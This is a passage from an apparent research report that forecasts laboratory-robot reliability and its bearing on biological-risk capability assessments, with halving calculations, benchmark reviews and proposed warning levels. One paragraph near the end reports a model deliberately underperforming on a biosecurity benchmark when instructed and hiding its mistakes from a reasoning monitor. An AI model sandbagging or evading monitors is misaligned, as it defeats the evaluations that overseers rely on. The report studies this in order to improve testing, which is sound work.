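To complete a 50-step procedure nine times in ten, a robot can fail at only about 0.2% of its steps. Suppose it now fails at 10%, the worse end of what Genesis AI claims for its own robot. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 50, and the number of halvings needed is

log₂(10 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 5.6

Counting from the end of 2026, if failures halve every six months, the robot matches human hands in 2.8 years, in late 2029. If they halve every year, it takes 5.6 years, until mid-2032, and if they halve every two years, it takes 11.3 years, until early 2038.

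The starting point matters a lot too.

| Failure rate today | Where it comes from | Halvings to reach 0.2% | Years, halving every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Tasks that Generalist chose for GEN-1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% | Genesis AI's individual steps, at worst | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 45% | Unscrewing a tube cap, in BioProVLA-Agent | 7.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

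Two forecasters who both expect failures to halve every year could therefore give dates more than five years apart, only because one watched a robot pack phones and the other watched one open tubes.

Steady halving is also an assumption. Engineers tend to fix the most common causes of failure first, so progress could slow as the remaining failures come from rarer problems, such as damp caps and oddly torn bags. Robots could also improve faster by recovering from failures. For steps that allow a second attempt, a robot that detects 80% of its failures and retries each of those once cuts a 10% failure rate to 2.8%, which is almost two halvings.

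### What anyone has measured twice

To find a halving time, researchers have to test robots on the same steps at different dates and count the failures. None of the laboratory projects has done this. Generalist comes closest among the robot companies. On three tasks, GEN-0 failed 36% of the time and GEN-1 failed 1%, so the failure rate halved more than five times. But the company picked the tasks, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

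The best measurement of failures over several years comes from cars. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, used Tesla drivers' reports of how far the self-driving software went before a person had to take over. METR found that this distance grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, so failures per mile halved about every 20 months. At that rate, a robot with a 10% failure rate would take 9.4 years to reach 0.2%, in the middle of 2036.

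Tesla's figure has problems of its own. Drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Driving also doesn't require the car to grip objects, as a robot must in laboratory work.

The most relevant test for robot arms comes from *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which had nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control the same two-armed robot. The models used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next. They had 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and standing bottles upright, with up to 40 actions per attempt. Between July and October 2026, the best average score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days).

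The score measures partial progress, so its growth doesn't show that failures are halving at the same rate, which would take a robot from 10% failures to 0.2% in ten months. Putting one of three objects in a safe earns 25%, for example, even if the model then knocks the safe shut. The best model scored 48%, and full completion was rare. That score can double only about once more before it reaches 100%, so its growth must slow within a couple of months even if the models keep improving quickly.

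A rough conversion gives a slower rate. The trend implies a best score of about 17% in early July, so the gap to a perfect score shrank from roughly 83% to 52% in 12 weeks, equivalent to halving about every four months. If that rate applied to failure per step and continued for years, it would be faster than even the optimistic assumption, but three months of partial scores aren't enough to establish either condition.

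The results differ by task. The five stronger models each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while the four weaker ones, including one from early July, did so in at most 25%. The stronger models therefore failed less than half as often. But across all nine models, only six of 180 attempts stood a single bottle upright, and none stood up two. The bottles were awkwardly far from the robot, which made the task unusually hard, though laboratories also put bottles in awkward places.

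Leet and colleagues also counted how often the grippers closed on nothing, which is the closest figure to a per-step failure rate. It was 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the WetRobo agent, and between 32% and 39% for three of the stronger models. These figures are weak evidence that the failure rate halved in two months, because Opus 5, one of the older and weaker models, already missed only 33% of the time. Opus 5 scored badly because it took an average of 6.7 actions to position the gripper and ran out of moves, so much of the improvement since then may be in efficiency rather than accuracy.

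Five of the six researchers belong to Robocurve, a startup that builds robot evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such tests matter. Also, a language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded every attempt, including its own, from video. The experiment is still the best of its kind, and repeating it in a year would be more informative than almost anything else on the subject.

No repeated measurement shows halving every six or 12 months for long enough to base a forecast on. The 24-month assumption has slightly better support from Tesla's 20-month halving time, but only if robot hands improve about as fast as cars.

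### Why software time horizons don't carry over

METR is best known for tracking a different trend, the growth in AI models' 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023 on METR's revised set of tasks. In 2025 METR already put the best models' horizons at around 100 minutes, but robots still can't do a cell-culture session, which takes a person about an hour.

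One reason is that succeeding half the time isn't good enough. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute, a robot needs a 50% horizon of about 6.6 hours to finish a one-hour session 90% of the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also notes that horizons at 80% success are several times shorter than at 50%.

Human working time is also a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a robot. Filling 384 wells takes a person longer than opening a bag of flasks, but it is easier for a robot. A robot's horizon could therefore look very long or very short depending on which tasks the researchers included.

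Even for software, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They suggest that a similar measure for robotics might need something other than human time. For laboratory work, the number of physical contacts that have to go right might work better.

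Software is also unusually easy for AI to learn from. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes part of the progress in software to abundant data and accurate feedback. OpenAI trained an early coding model on 54 million public repositories. A program can be tested in seconds, whereas harm to cells may take days to show.

METR looked beyond software. Horizons on mathematics, science and programming tests were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen grew about as quickly but were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also gathered data from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but its main findings don't include a trend for them. METR leaves it to future work to check whether the time humans need predicts difficulty on these tasks. Tesla is therefore the only physical example.

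The software trend could still speed up robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robotics has so far depended only weakly on the best language models, because robot companies mostly scale up their own models with their own data. Above some level of ability, though, a language model might control robots directly or greatly improve how companies train them. Forecasts based on robotics data alone would then give dates that are too late.

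Recent tests give this argument some support. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could both command the arms and write programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, including assembly and towel folding, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Astra beat all 40 published robot policies on a simulated benchmark. But on physical arms it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the hardware, and the researchers stopped after 33 trials.

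The results also depend heavily on how much control the language model has. When Anthropic compared successive models in July 2026, those that controlled an arm's movements directly completed the full task between 0 and 5.5% of the time. Newer models did better when they could use a pretrained policy for the movement. If that remains true, better language models will help, but laboratories will still have to wait for better policies.

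### Cars, warehouses and the usual ten years

Forecasters can also use the record of earlier robots, which doesn't require measuring a trend. For self-driving cars, the wait between the first convincing demonstration and public service depends on which demonstration counts as convincing. In 2007 several cars drove themselves through traffic on a closed course in a contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years later. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts five major cities with Waymo service in 2025 and expects ten by the end of 2026.

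Waymo still relies on people to answer passengers' calls and send the cars commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers left open. In May 2026, Waymo also pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents. A laboratory robot with that much human help would not pass threshold A, which allows no intervention between start and finish.

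Warehouse picking is a better comparison for a laboratory because mistakes do little harm and the robot has to grip objects. Amazon held its first contest for picking robots in 2015 and announced its Vulcan robot in 2025. Ambi Robotics' machines were sorting packages commercially by about 2021, though that is easier than taking varied items off crowded shelves. Epoch AI now rates picking as a commercial success in spaces built for it. Picking robots therefore took between six and ten years to get from the first contest to useful service.

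Robotic picking took most of a decade even though dropping a parcel doesn't kill anyone. This weakens a common reply to the self-driving comparison, that cars took so long only because their mistakes can kill.

If GEN-1 and WetRobo in 2026 count as the first convincing demonstrations for laboratories, a wait of six to 13 years puts useful service between 2032 and 2039. If Maholo's work with stem cells in 2022 counts, the range is 2028 to 2035. The dates are rough because they depend on which demonstration the forecaster chooses. Both examples also come from the minority of robot ideas that succeeded, so a forecast based only on them doesn't account for the possibility of failure.

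These histories also include the time it takes to build a business. Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work for a few dozen customers. This is a good reason to expect most laboratories to adopt robots slowly, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait for the first robot that passes threshold B, since that takes only one working robot.

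### Brooks keeps score

Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and grades them himself. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040, adding "I hope!" He expected a robot that can get around almost any American home to be available as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

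In mid-2026 he declared two of his robot predictions correct 18 months early. He had predicted that neither robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks nor robots that carry a package from a van into a house would arrive before 2028. He has seen no convincing demonstration of the package robot and no reliable demonstration of even one of the elderly-care tasks. He points out that existing food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery. Someone loads the robot, the customer unloads it, and a remote operator steps in when it gets stuck.

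Brooks's record is a reason for caution about early dates. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot appears in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a long list of correct ones is little evidence of when anything will happen. Brooks admits that several of his dates now look too optimistic. He also sometimes claims to have been right when what arrives differs from what people promised, as with Waymo's remote helpers. In his prediction about hands, only "by 2040" could turn out too optimistic, and he had doubts about that himself.

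### How many robots factories can build

Even a perfect policy needs a robot to run on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that trend continued, factories would make about 75 million a year by 2031. They call current growth anomalous because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than work.

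The supply of gears would limit production long before 2031. Each main joint needs a precision reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. Today's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the current pace, production would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. Denain and Rivière expect gear output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

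They also consider what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and often more than two years in the West. They think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

Laboratories mostly need robot arms, and factories already make about 570,000 a year. Even 1% of that would be 5,700 arms, so arm production won't delay the first laboratories to pass any threshold. Hands could be scarcer. Tesla's latest Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copy it, each humanoid could need at least three times as many gears.

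None of these figures measures skill. Production could double every six months for years while the robots still could not uncap a tube, and a single capable arm could pass threshold B in a year when sales fell. The production data are most useful for estimating how quickly a breakthrough could spread.

### What the published forecasts ask

A few forecasts are quoted often enough to need checking. Rintamaki makes the boldest one in *The One Nine Thesis*. The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions from its users, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys AI specialists and people with good forecasting records.

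| Who | Forecast | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, September 2025 | Not in two years, five "or even 10" | Humanoids as surgeons or butlers |
| Lee, in Nautilus | Five to ten years | Humanoids that match every human movement |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% chance before 2030 | A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video and costs under $20,000 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Median of August 2032 | A reliable, general household robot |
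| Rintamaki | Possible by the end of 2026 | Human speed and 90% reliability on general tasks |
| Brooks, 2018 | 2030 to 2040 | Dexterous hands that anyone can buy |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI that beats top professionals in mainly non-physical jobs |

Goldberg was answering a question about claims that robots would soon outperform surgeons. Passaging cells is much easier than surgery, so his ten-year forecast doesn't rule out reaching threshold A sooner. In the same UC Berkeley News interview, republished by The Robot Report, he said no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Less than a year later, DeepMind reported that its robots unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time. Unscrewing a bulb is only half of changing it, and his forecast could still be right, but his examples are quickly becoming outdated.

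The 74% on Metaculus comes from 112 forecasters and is up from 45% in October 2025. The question's criteria are price, sale and learning from video. Its wording sets no success rate, so a $15,000 robot that learned to move flasks from a video but dropped half of them might count, depending on the detailed rules. The household question is closer to what a laboratory needs because it requires a reliable robot. But only 53 people had answered it, and their range, April 2029 to June 2038, covers almost every date that optimists and sceptics argue about.

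The One Nine prediction is easier to check because its deadline is close. Rintamaki wrote that manipulation "could be" human speed with 90% reliability, which makes the claim hard to refute, and he accepts that the available tests are primitive. By autumn 2026, robots had passed 90% only on tasks their developers had prepared for. π0.7's success rate was 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, and Physical Intelligence's robot was several times slower than a person on most of Holson's list. Unless there is a surprising result by the end of December, the prediction was too early for general tasks. A prediction limited to a few well-rehearsed tasks would have been about right.

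The Forecasting Research Institute's question, whose answer is often quoted as a date for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), does not cover robots. Its definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. That condition could be met while every laboratory still needed a technician, or after robots had passed all three thresholds.

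In the same survey, experts predicted the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Experts can therefore underestimate progress in software, but forecasts about robots have often been too optimistic. Moravec expected general-purpose robots by 2010, and Chris Urmson aimed to have self-driving cars ready before his son was old enough for a driving licence, an age his son reached years ago.

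### Illustrative dates for the three thresholds

The halving calculation can produce dates by which a robot would do a known, unfamiliar, or rare procedure more cheaply than a person. All the dates below count from the end of 2026 and illustrate what the assumptions imply.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Time for failures per step to halve | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
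| Failure rate today in a prepared laboratory | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate today in an unfamiliar laboratory | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Failure rate required | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Extra years for rare, one-off procedures | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| *Illustrative results* | | | |
| Threshold A | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Early 2038 |
| Threshold B | Early 2030 | Early 2034 | Early 2042 |
| Threshold C | 2031 | 2039 | 2052 |

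The failure rates for unfamiliar laboratories come from π0.7's success rates of 60 to 80% on new tasks, none of which was laboratory work. The extra years for threshold C are guesses. The slow column adds ten years because cars and warehouse robots took about that long to go from demonstration to service. The fast column assumes that coding agents will soon make setup cheap. Carroll would probably choose the slow column for C, whatever he thought about A.

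The calculation also assumes a 50-step procedure, independent failures, no retries and a robot fast enough not to spoil the samples. Some of these assumptions make the dates too late. If biologists cut the procedure from 50 steps to 20, it could tolerate a failure rate of about 0.5% per step. Reaching that rate would take 1.3 fewer halvings, or about 16 months less in the middle column. If the robot also noticed and retried most of its failures, it would need almost two fewer halvings still on the steps where retrying is safe.

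Other choices make the dates too early. A 10% failure rate is generous for tube caps, and the worst step limits the whole procedure. The fast column puts B six months after A, which assumes that an unfamiliar laboratory is only slightly harder than a familiar one. The VLA's failure in WetRobo's second laboratory doesn't fit that assumption.

The table is about robots that handle bottles, caps and bags much as they come from the supplier, so it also excludes systems that avoid the hard steps. RoboCulture already puts its pipette into wells with a failure rate of about 1%, and BioMARS needs only occasional help. Engineers could get a similar system past threshold A for one procedure well before 2029.

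The three columns are not equally likely, and the real outcome may fall outside their range. The fast column assumes that progress in language models will keep carrying over to robots, and the evidence for that is a few months old. The slow column is supported by the only multi-year measurement of failures, but that measurement comes from a different kind of machine. For threshold A, a range much narrower than 2029 to 2038 would be hard to defend.

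### What would move each date

The halving time affects every row of the table, so measuring it should come first. Leet and colleagues could repeat their tests in late 2027 and report how often the grippers close on nothing. The best rate is now about 32%. A drop to 8% would mean two halvings in a year and make the fast column much more believable, while a rate still near a third would do the same for the slow column.

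The A-Lab's 18 months of fault records may already contain an easier measurement. Breaking them down by quarter might give the first halving time from a working laboratory. It would describe fixed automation, which usually improves more slowly than a robot that learns, but it would at least come from work with real samples.

The most informative evidence about threshold A would be a long run of complete sessions on an ordinary bench with nobody intervening. A robot with a true completion rate of 90% would complete 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so a run of 30, spread over several months of deliveries, would be strong evidence that a robot had passed the threshold. The developers would have to announce the run in advance, because if they picked their best streak afterwards, it could be due to luck.

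For threshold B, researchers would have to take the same robot to several laboratories and compare its failure rate there with the rate in its home laboratory. The dates in the table are based on failures being two to four times as common in an unfamiliar laboratory. If they were only one and a half times as common, then in the middle column B would follow A by about seven months instead of a year and a half. A robot that needed its engineers at every new site would delay B by more than the table allows for.

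The date for threshold C depends most on evidence about what it costs to have a robot perform a procedure it has never done before. No one has yet published the full cost of a first successful run, including the engineer's time and any ruined samples, alongside what a technician would have charged. A handful of such comparisons in which the robot cost less would remove most of the five-year delay in the middle column.

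## How capability assessments should prepare

The illustrative dates for when a robot might first carry out an unfamiliar procedure in an unfamiliar laboratory are 2030 and 2042. People who assess AI models for biological risk have to prepare for both, and their current tests would give them little warning. Most of those tests measure what a model knows or how much it helps a person, so a model's scores wouldn't change if robots suddenly became able to handle flasks.

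### What the developers' tests assume

OpenAI tracks severe risks under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counts as Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI hypothesises in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. It tests for these with four sets of written questions.

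| Questions about | Expert score used for comparison | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it beat the experts' score on three of the four test sets. On the tacit-knowledge set, it did so only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound. Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

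The definition of Critical seems to cover robots, since a full engineering cycle includes physical work. But the four current tests for it measure how well a model predicts experimental results, such as how a small change to a protein affects its function. Astra fell short on all four, so it is reasonable to conclude that it isn't Critical. If a later model passed them, OpenAI would still not know whether machines could do the physical work. The company could find out, because it has already connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory.

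Anthropic also defines its levels by what a person lacks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the model at CB-1, the level at which a person with only basic technical training could get significant help from it in making a known weapon. Anthropic judges that it falls short of CB-2, which would require it to replace the rare expert talent that the company considers the limiting factor for new weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the biology findings for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, which also stays below CB-2. The evidence includes graded written reports by teams of experts, so it too mainly concerns planning.

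If expertise is the limiting factor for CB-2, leaving robots out of that assessment makes little difference. It matters more for CB-1, because people with only a basic background are the most likely to fail at lab work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", and the company's biology assessors should want to know what that progress was.

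The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers automated laboratories. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a review of the report's biology section, one change since the previous year is that AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also covers agents that coordinate whole workflows, including laboratory automation. Assessors therefore know about laboratory automation, but they still need a way to measure it.

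### Which tests would register a better robot

Written tests are cheap and quick to repeat. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, designed the virology questions to cover tacit and visual knowledge as well as textbook facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents another written test, defends measuring knowledge even when equipment and materials are the real obstacles, on the grounds that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove them. If so, a high written score becomes more worrying as robots improve, and assessors need a forecast of that improvement to interpret it.

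Some tests have AI systems control laboratory machines. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to program a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. Nine experts with up to five hours each averaged 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs. The researchers then tried an older model, o4-mini-high, with a real robot, and all three experiments worked. A person gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit and photographs of the machine, told it what was in each well, and passed back any error messages.

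Three successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. More importantly for a forecast, the robot began with the plates and liquids already in place. Because it was fixed automation, the test would detect improvements in a model's programming but not in a robot arm's ability to open the bottles.

| Type of test | Who does the handling | Would better robots change the result? |
|---|---|---|
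| Written questions | Nobody | No |
| Trial with human novices | The novices | Only if they can use the robots |
| Model programs a liquid handler | People load it, and the machine moves the liquid | Barely |
| Model controls an arm at an ordinary bench, as in WetRobo | The arm | Yes |

### What 153 novices could do

The largest public trial with novices took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together stood in for a demanding virology procedure. They received safety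 training but no technical instruction.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The models might have cut the chance of success to a quarter of what it was without them, or multiplied it by 2.6.

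The detailed results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they finished about six days earlier. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

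This is weak evidence about robots, because people did the handling in both groups. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to language models combined with "tools that automate laboratory workflows". The language models tested were also more than a year older than today's.

Researchers could add robots to the trial design and compare groups given a model, a robot, both, or neither. But the original trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and splitting its 153 people four ways would leave about 38 in each group. It would be cheaper to measure the robot's reliability separately, since an arm can repeat a task a thousand times. A trial with people could then test only whether novices can get the robot to do what they want.

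### Whether tacit knowledge will remain a barrier

Assessors who expect tacit knowledge to hold novices back for a long time can point to the 93 to 95% of participants who didn't complete the core tasks. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills such as sterile technique better than text does. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the broader sceptical argument that information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, and that assessors must also study the physical parts.

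Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND think assessors overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. They cite people without formal training who taught themselves complex technical work, and argue that written instructions can convey more of a procedure than assessors assume. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet-only group learned without a teacher to keep human cells healthy through three rounds of passaging, which researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

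The low completion rate also isn't all due to tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, the language models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. A model that made fewer of these mistakes would help even if the novice's manual skill were no better. The barrier therefore seems low for cell culture, and we can't tell from the trial how much of the difficulty in the other tasks came from practical skill.

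A third possibility is that machines will acquire the skill, so that it matters less whether people can learn it. An electronic pipette already controls the plunger, which otherwise takes a trained thumb. A biologist who can't explain what "gently" means can still demonstrate it while a camera or a sensor glove records her. The robots in EgoScale learned from video, as the novices did.

This view could be right regardless of what the other two sides conclude about people. The evidence for it is strongest for prepared benches, where RoboCulture and Maholo have kept cells growing. It is weaker for unfamiliar benches, partly because most recordings don't include force. A machine that has learned a skill helps only people who can use it, so assessors also need to know who has access.

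### Recording who does the handling

*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that the meaning of an evaluation often depends on design choices that its developers never documented. Who does the physical work is one of these. Each risk judgment should state it plainly enough for someone else to check a year later. For a harmless task such as routine cell culture, the record might look like this:

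| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Steps that still need a person | Opening bags and flasks, loading the centrifuge, recovering from mistakes |
| Best evidence from robots | BioMARS passages cells at a prepared bench with occasional help |
| Missing evidence | A whole session in a laboratory that is new to the robot |
| Who could use such a robot | Laboratories that can afford an engineered installation |
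| What changes if the assumption fails | Results from human novices no longer limit the estimate |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if a robot reaches a warning level |

The record also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two assessors may rate the same model differently because they disagree about how much the model knows or about how much robots can do.

### Retesting when only the robot has changed

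Suppose a model writes a correct procedure 90% of the time and a robot then has to complete 50 steps. If the robot completes each step correctly 99% of the time, the two together succeed in about 54% of attempts. Raising the robot's reliability to 99.8% per step brings that to 81% with the same model. A perfect model with the original robot would reach only 61%.

Developers usually reassess risk when they build a new model. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of an Anthropic system card, explains that the company must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its previous risk report. Anthropic also publishes these reports regularly, so it could cover robots in them without changing its policy. It would need to decide in advance which events would prompt a retest. Sensible choices include the release of a robot model that learns from a few minutes of demonstrations,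 a large fall in the price of robot arms, or a kit that lets a coding agent control them.

### Harmless tasks in unseen laboratories

Assessors don't need dangerous materials to measure how well a robot handles laboratory equipment. A robot that can't open a bottle of salt solution can't open any similar bottle, whatever is inside. The test tasks should include the physical difficulties of real laboratory work, such as clear plastic, damp caps, small targets and liquids that spill, but they don't have to involve the same biology.

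In a good test, the robot would work in several new laboratories under the conditions suggested for threshold B, and the staff there would choose the bottles and flasks. The robot might uncap a bottle, move coloured water into a plate and put the plate in an incubator. Weighing the plate would show how much liquid arrived. Filling some wells with sterile medium and checking them for cloudiness a few days later would reveal contamination. The testers should count every time a person steps in, and publish the failures along with the successes.

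Assessors should also test new AI models and new robot arms separately, changing one while keeping the other fixed. If only a new arm lets the system open more caps, they should watch robot companies more closely than AI developers.

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the WMDP benchmark, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But a fumbled cap looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose, so testers should also have a person control the same arm. If the person succeeds easily and the model doesn't, testers should look for the cause in the model or its program.

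### How early to set a warning level

The halving calculation behind the illustrative dates also shows how much notice a warning level would give before robots reach the 0.2% failure target for a 50-step procedure. If the failure rate halves every six months, a robot that fails 2% of the time would reach the target in about 20 months, after about 3.3 halvings. A robot that fails 0.5% of the time would reach it in about eight months.

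| Failure rate at the warning | Months left, halving every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1% | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.5% | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Eight months is too short to learn much from a new trial. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, not counting planning, recruitment or the eight weeks in the laboratory. If preparation takes 18 months and the robot's own test results take six months to appear, the warning must come two years ahead. At the fast rate, that is four halvings, so the warning level should be 16 times the target, or 3.2%.

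Even that may be too late, because 0.2% is a standard for a laboratory that wants a procedure to work the first time. A robot that fails at 2% of steps completes a 50-step procedure about 36% of the time. If someone can make five attempts and tell which one worked, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. Assessors should therefore treat 2% as the target for procedures that people can repeat. At the fast rate, a warning two years before robots reach that target would come when they fail at 32% of steps. The illustrative dates were based on the assumption that robots now fail at 20 to 40% of steps in unfamiliar laboratories, so on the fast view assessors should start preparing now.

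The levels below follow from that reasoning. They apply to a robot working at an ordinary bench it has not used before, because some robots already fail only about 1% of the time on selected tasks in prepared settings.

| Failures per step | 50 steps finished first time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practically never | Record the handling assumption in every judgment and test robots twice a year |
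| 10% | 0.5% | Run trials in which novices direct robots, and agree screening rules with facilities |
| 2% | 36% | Stop treating unskilled hands as a barrier for procedures the robot can do |

At the fast rate, robots would take about 10 months to go from 30% to 10%, and another 14 months to reach 2%. At the slow rate, the first stage would take more than three years and the second more than four and a half.

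### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot opens 1,500 bottles without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.2%, the chance of this would be 0.998 to the power 1,500, or about 5%. The testers could then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.2%. The number of failure-free trials needed for this confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate being ruled out, so 150 trials are enough for 2% and about 30 for 10%. One failure raises the number needed for 0.2% from 1,500 to nearly 2,400.

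A robot could complete 1,500 trials in three and a half days of continuous work if each attempt took three and a half minutes, about what WetRobo's agent took to reopen its incubator door. Thirty complete sessions of 50 steps would also provide 1,500 steps, and would test whether the robot can do them in sequence.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and trials with 1,500 bottles in one room aren't. Suppose a robot works perfectly in nine laboratories out of ten and always fails in the tenth. Testers who visit only one laboratory have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however many bottles they test. They would need to visit 29 laboratories to have a 95% chance of finding one where the robot fails. About 50 trials in each of 29 laboratories would be much more informative than 1,500 in one.

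While robots are still clumsy, a small test is enough to show that they haven't reached a warning level. If a robot fails 10 times in 100 trials, its true failure rate is very probably between 5% and 18%, so testers can be confident that it hasn't reached a warning level of 2%. Assessors can therefore start with a small test and save larger ones for when the result is close to the warning level.

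### Checking customers and orders

Cloud laboratories can check who is ordering an experiment and why. AI developers already screen users of their most capable biology models. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic has a verification programme for life-science organisations that want to use Mythos. A cloud laboratory could ask for similar evidence, and should also confirm that the order fits the customer's stated work.

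Order screening has to cover the whole experiment. A request to uncap a bottle or warm a plate gives almost no indication of its purpose, and a filter on a language model may receive only a request for robot code. The facility can screen orders more effectively because it receives the full procedure and knows which materials go into it. Ginkgo's system already had a program that rejected designs its machines couldn't carry out. Facilities could add a check at the same point to send unusual orders to a biologist.

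Screening is easier when the operator supplies the materials, because when customers send their own tubes, the operator has to trust the label or test the contents. Stocking reagents on site therefore makes a cloud laboratory easier to supervise, and it is also the arrangement most useful to an AI system.

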